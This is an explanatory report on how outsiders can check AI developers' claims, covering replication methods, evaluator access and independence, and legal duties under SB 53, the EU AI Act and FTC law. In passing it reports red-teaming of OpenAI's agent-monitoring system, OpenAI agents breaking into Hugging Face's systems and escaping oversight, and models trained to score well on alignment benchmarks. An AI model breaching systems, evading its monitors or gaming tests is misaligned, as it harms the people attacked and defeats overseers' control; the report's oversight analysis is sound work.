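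The people behind these formats overlap, which should make the formats easier to combine. Dhar also co-wrote Evaluation Cards, as did David Manheim, whom the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces as head of methodology at the consensus project. Reuel and colleagues argue that another standard won't solve the problem on its own, and that shared software should reuse what developers have already published. That could work well for benchmark scores, which existing databases hold, but not yet for steering controls or concept labels, because those databases have no fields for them. Adding the new items to Evaluation Cards, which accepts changes proposed by outside contributors, would be better than asking developers to complete another form.

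## Independent replication

A developer can fill in a reporting checklist honestly and still publish a wrong number, for example because its scoring code has a bug. To find such errors, a second team usually has to run the test itself. Few teams do so publicly. In the Evaluation Cards database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party. How much a second team can check depends on what the developer lets it see.

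### Levels of access

Each level in the table usually includes the ones above it.

| Access | Benchmark parity | Interpretability | Steerability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Recompute margins and error bars | Check definitions and arithmetic | Look for missing controls | Check whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Paid interface | Rerun the tests and write new ones | Test only how the prompt affects answers | Test only the controls the developer offers | Try to misuse the product with its safeguards on |
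| Weights | Fix the exact version | Test concepts, labels and the residual | Edit concepts, with random controls | Measure ability without safeguards or after further training |
| Training data and code | Search the training data for test questions | Retrain without the interpretable part | Retrain without the steering training | Test whether removing hazardous text lowered an ability |
| Work inside the company | Look for tests the announcement left out | Examine a closed model's activations | Edit a closed model's activations | Examine monitoring, incidents and unreleased models |

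Basu and colleagues could test Steerling-8B's concept edits because Guide Labs had published the weights. They could not have retrained the model with the concept layer removed, because they did not have Guide Labs' training data.

The paid interface to a closed model is enough to check most parity claims but few safety claims, because the model may refuse tasks it is able to do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that rate how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level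 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so on this account no outside evaluator can currently rule out deception by a company.

### The procedure

1. Reproduce the developer's number with its own setup: the same model version, questions, prompts, settings and scoring code. Decide beforehand how close the two scores must be to count as a match.

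2. Run the test again without changing anything. The gap between the two runs shows how much the score moves by itself.

3. Change one element at a time, such as the prompt wording, the rule for extracting answers or the model that acts as judge. Restore the original setup before the next change, or nobody will be able to tell which change moved the score.

4. Test the claim on new material. For parity, this means fresh questions of the same kind. For interpretability and steering, it means randomly drawn concepts and passages that the developer did not choose, and for safety, scenarios that the model did not train on.

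5. Show the developer the results before publishing, so that it can correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. Then publish every run, including the failures.

New questions are a better test than the original ones, but a tester who starts with them and gets a low score won't know whether the new questions were harder, the setup was different or the original score was wrong.

METR's November 2026 estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how much the third step can matter. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models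 from all developers. METR's overall conclusion was "around twice", but it said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The procedure also assumes that the developer has made a claim specific enough to replicate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make structured claims about it that anyone could cleanly falsify. Even when a company reports scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders struggle to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. An outsider could therefore reproduce such a score exactly and still learn little about the risk.

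### When the scores don't match

Suppose a developer reports a score of 80% on 1,000 questions and an outsider gets 74% on the same questions. The gap has four main possible explanations, and the outsider should rule out the innocent ones before calling the claim false.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. A model that chooses its words partly at random will score differently each time, but at this level of accuracy, fewer than 5% of pairs of runs on 1,000 questions should differ by more than about 3.5 points. A six-point gap is therefore probably not due to chance.

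To find a difference in setup, the outsider needs the model's individual answers from the developer's test. If the model gave the same answers in both tests but the marks differ, the scoring code caused the difference. If answers in the outsider's test stop mid-sentence, the length limit was probably too low.

The model may also have changed, because a company can update a hosted model without renaming it. An outsider with the weights can check that they match the developer's by comparing file hashes, but a paying customer can only request a dated version, which the company may no longer offer.

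If none of these explains the gap, the outsider can report that the claim failed to reproduce. This failure doesn't show dishonesty, since a mistake in the developer's spreadsheet would look the same from outside. The next step is to ask the developer to rerun the test with an observer present.

A match can mislead too, because an outsider who uses the developer's scoring code will reproduce any fault in it.

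### How many new questions a replication needs

A replication with too few questions will often miss a real problem. Suppose the developer's 80% came from 1,000 questions, and the outsider wants an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of five points on new ones. The number of new questions is:

*n* = *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) / [(*d* / 2.80)² − *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) / *N*]

Here *p₁* is the reported score, *N* the developer's number of questions, *d* the drop and *p₂* the score after the drop. The 2.80 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection. With these figures:

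*n* = 0.1875 / (0.000319 − 0.000160) ≈ 1,180

With only 100 new questions, the outsider would detect the drop about one time in five. But writing more questions can't make up for a small original test. If the developer had used 200 questions, its own score would be so uncertain that the outsider could reliably detect only drops of more than about eight points, even with unlimited new questions.

### Who runs outside tests

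The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous abilities, as they did with Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis runs many developers' models on common benchmarks. Epoch AI has also graded models on tasks from its own work and found a gap that did not show up in its benchmark index.

All of these tests measure what models can do. METR also examines how companies supervise their models, which nobody can do through a paid interface. In a three-week exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October 2026.

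METR has also investigated a July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, one per agent run. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which would otherwise have stayed inside OpenAI.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

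On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to see this information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

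Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the METR team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. This was a change from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have blocked. METR had published without a company veto before, though. The agreements behind its industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave the participating companies no right to approve the report.

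Under the terms METR disclosed in November, Anthropic kept the power to redact any non-public information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a narrower power over "certain sensitive findings", which suggests a short list of categories. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the arrangement protects METR's conclusions much better than it protects the evidence for them.

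For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

On 27 November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic why it had redacted so much of the resulting report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

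The refusal leaves the public with only METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. White did not offer the parliamentary committee, which is not a regulator, even a confidential reading. A second evaluator with the same access as METR could settle whether METR read the evidence correctly without making any of it public.

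### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who may publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment or from OpenAI for the incident review. Anthropic did supply free tokens for its assessment, which METR used mostly for data analysis. An auditor paid by the company it assesses has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and to observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also propose standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they stand to benefit if this work grows.

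Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The METR team seems to meet the financial part of this standard, but operational independence is harder for people who work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools.

An evaluator also needs control over the tests. If a company picks the metrics, the evaluator can confirm that the scores are accurate but not that the metrics are the ones that matter. A review's scope can be just as limiting. METR's incident review covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's own investigation. METR stated these limits, so readers can see what its conclusions don't cover.

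Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

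The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic created the arrangement voluntarily and could end it. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but they don't give METR a regulator's powers. METR's record offers some reassurance about closeness, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to criticise Anthropic's August report as bluntly as METR did. A better test would be whether METR keeps its access after a finding that prevents Anthropic from releasing a model.

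### What an evaluator should disclose

Readers can judge evaluators' independence only if evaluators describe their own position. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things evaluators should report. It also scores 20 reports on AI models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

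| Feature | What to disclose | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Model version, threats considered, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | Methods, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the evaluators could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, conflicts of interest and contract limits | 0.15 |
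| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

Seven of the reports came from outside evaluators (government institutes, METR and Apollo Research), and all seven scored zero on integrity. The three reports that earned a point came from developers, and they tended to describe contracts with the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not with the evaluators. The scores measure only what a report disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean that anyone had a conflict of interest.

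METR's disclosures in November 2026 were much better on exactly these points, since they covered its payment, staffing, access and redaction terms.

None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings out of date. This is a serious gap for safety claims that depend on a model's limited abilities. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

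### What outside evaluations cover, and what companies do about them

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It scores how much detail they gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

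The paper's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average about 0.56, so the 0.77 average probably includes studies that developers published later. More importantly, the team found third-party papers by searching for work on each topic, so a paper on bias could hardly score zero for bias, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. The gap between the two averages therefore mostly shows that developers leave topics out, and is weaker evidence that they are careless about the ones they cover.

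Outsiders can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. Only 8% of the release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties had published almost nothing on it because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us".

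Publishing a finding doesn't guarantee a response. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 1,120 findings, 211 were adverse ones about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

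For 154 of the 179 (86%), Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed without saying so, because a fix counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding that prompted it. Outsiders can sometimes check for an undisclosed fix by running the original test on the company's next model. If the failure is gone, the company may have fixed it, or the new model may have improved for other reasons. A public reply to each finding would take the company very little effort.

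### Why companies limit access, and how to test without it

Companies have good reason to worry about security, because attackers could steal secrets from any outside evaluator that holds them. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it to spend a large amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. Working on company equipment, as the team at Anthropic does, reduces this risk because the data can stay on the company's systems.

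Companies have a legitimate concern about trade secrets, but they already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse documents that auditors aren't allowed to read and give them only a summary, though the auditors would then have to verify that system too.

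Time is the hardest constraint. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* said the timing of audits often conflicts with pressure to release quickly. Parity and interpretability tests can wait until after the release because customers will still benefit from a correction then. Tests for severe dangers can't always wait, particularly for open models, because the developer cannot recall published weights.

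In principle, a developer can prove it ran a test without showing anyone the weights. It first publishes a hash of the weights file. The developer and evaluator then load the weights, the questions and the scoring code into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave runs the test, and the chip signs a statement containing the score and hashes of all three files. Anyone can check the signature against the chipmaker's public key and compare the weights' hash with the published one. The evaluator's questions also stay secret, so the developer can't train the next model on them.

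Readers still have to trust the chipmaker and assume that nobody has broken into the enclave. They also don't know whether customers get the same weights, unless the public service issues signed statements too. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip, because it shows mathematically that a hidden file produced a given output. But for a large model, generating the proof takes far more computing power than running the test.

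Spot checks take much less work. The developer hands over its log of questions and answers, and the evaluator picks 60 entries at random and watches the developer rerun them on settings that make the model repeat its answers. If the developer had altered 5% of the log, the sample would include at least one altered answer about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The evaluator never handles the weights, but must confirm that the model on the developer's machine is the one that was released.

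## Legal duties to report accurately

An outside evaluator sees only what a developer agrees to show. A regulator can demand documents and seek penalties for a false statement, but only where a law covers that statement. California and the European Union have AI laws that cover claims about severe risks from the largest models. Ordinary consumer-protection law covers most other claims in a release announcement.

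### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text as enacted. The act applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

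Steerling-8B is below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,500 times less than the threshold.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card or model card counts if it contains the required information.

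| Developer | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Its website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use |
| Large developers, in addition | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under the developer's safety framework |

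The law requires only summaries, so a large developer could comply without publishing its prompts, the number of questions or what result would have changed its conclusion. If no third party was involved, it could comply by reporting that.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover claims about biased answers or bad medical advice.

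No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The rule covers blog posts and interviews as well as the transparency report. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so it doesn't protect a sincere but careless claim.

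Only the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while amending the bill. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services.

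Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, which matters because these staff can see evidence that outsiders can't.

Each company writes the safety framework that it must follow, so ambiguous wording can give it a defence. In an early dispute, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and other safety laws, and described its framework's wording as ambiguous.

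In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and on government bodies to verify what they disclose. The report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until it does, the state will often have only the same summaries as the public.

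### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and urged the state to avoid duplicating them.

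Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Few system cards include such conditions. The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself.

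The Code also requires evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

The AI Office can see the full Model Report, but companies publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. Members of the public therefore usually can't check an announcement against the full report.

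From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. Separate EU consumer rules cover misleading advertising.

The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that this duty has important gaps, and that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of the law's purpose. It also notes that EU regulators may share incident information with their US counterparts.

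### Advertising claims and the Workado case

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, whatever the size of the model. Under a policy from the 1980s, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective advertising claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that advertises a particular kind of evidence, for example by writing "tests prove", must have that evidence.

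The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to an AI product's stated accuracy in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Guessing would be about 50% accurate on an even mix of human and AI text.

The FTC alleged that Workado told customers it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when it had trained the model to work well only on academic writing. AI developers can make the same mistake by measuring a score under one set of conditions and advertising it as if it applied under all conditions.

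In its Federal Register notice (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado's 98% figure was untrue or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence for the figure when advertising it. The FTC therefore did not have to prove that the figure was false. Under the final order, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The FTC also required the company to keep that evidence and to email eligible customers about the settlement.

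The FTC approved the order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order was a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations or on how much evidence an AI company needs. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing but would probably require information about a model's training and testing.

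The rule requires a company to have its evidence before it makes a claim, but not to publish that evidence. A developer that announces a score in February and publishes the test in June has complied if it ran an adequate test before the announcement, but not if it ran the test in March. A dated log of the results would help an honest developer prove when it ran the test.

### The state suits against OpenAI

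On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company violated state consumer-protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. These allegations have not been tested in court.

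The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values.

In response to the eight states' lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it would work with the states on industry-wide policies. "Industry-leading" is a safety claim made without a measurement or comparator.

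The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, begins with "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls. A state can therefore use a product page as evidence of what a company promised, even if the system card is worded more carefully.

On 16 November, California filed its own suit over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, even a regulator may struggle to get the evidence.

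OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had cooperated with the attorney general's office. These allegations are also untested.

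### Three sample sentences

The table applies the US rules to three sentences. The first is Guide Labs' wording. The other two are invented and are treated as statements by a large frontier developer.

| Sentence | SB 53 | Consumer-protection law |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can explain every token it produces" | Does not apply | Difficult, because "explain" has several meanings |
| "The model matches the market leader on seven standard benchmarks" | Does not apply | Applies, and the regulator can ask for the scores |
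| "Our tests found that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons" | Applies | May apply if the claim would influence buyers |

The first sentence is too vague to support a straightforward case. The FTC judges an advertisement by what reasonable buyers take it to mean, and a hospital might take this one to mean that its staff could see the real reasons for every answer. The developer could reply that it meant only that each token's score splits exactly into parts. The FTC would first have to show that buyers understood it differently. "Detects known concepts with 96.2% AUC" would be much easier to act on, because it resembles Workado's 98% claim.

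A regulator could act on the parity sentence if the developer had no comparable scores when it published it. The sentence uses "matches" without specifying a margin, so the developer could defend a small shortfall but not a gap of 20 points. If the developer ran 20 benchmarks and chose the seven on which its model did best, the sentence could be literally true, and the regulator would have to argue that it misled buyers about the model's general ability.

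California could act on the safety sentence if the developer had run no such tests, or if the tests had shown that the model gave substantial help. A case over a weak test would be harder, because the developer could say it had relied on the result in good faith. The attorney general could still argue that relying on it was unreasonable, for example if the developer's own staff had warned that the testers made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities. In Europe, the AI Office could compare the sentence with the Model Report.

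By contrast, OpenAI's claim of "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" would be hard to challenge under any of these laws. American courts treat such boasts as "puffery", which they don't expect reasonable buyers to take as fact.

### More accurate or less specific?

A company can reduce its legal risk by checking a claim or by making it vaguer, and making it vaguer takes less work. A regulator can check a developer's statement that its model failed 19 of 20 dangerous tasks, but not a statement that the developer takes safety seriously. The risk of a lawsuit could therefore lead companies to leave the most useful claims out of their announcements.

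Compulsory trial registration in medicine provides some evidence for this worry, since many entries were too vague to show whether researchers had switched outcomes.

Still, companies can't make every claim vague. Buyers want numbers, and the substantiation rule gives companies a reason to test properly before advertising them. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The good-faith exemption makes precise claims less risky for developers that have tested carefully and kept records.

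As a result, performance figures will probably become somewhat more accurate and safety claims less specific, because a benchmark score helps sell a model, while a precise statement about biological weapons mostly creates legal risk. The possibility of a much larger case may also affect wording more than the penalties do. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That is 18,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, though the settlement concerned much more than wording.

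Lawmakers could discourage vague reports by requiring specific facts, such as the number of test questions, the threshold and the safeguards' error rates. A company that left them out would then break the law even if every sentence in its report were true. Companies could challenge such a rule in court, as xAI has done with another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj explains that xAI argues the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to speak and to disclose trade secrets, and that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing.
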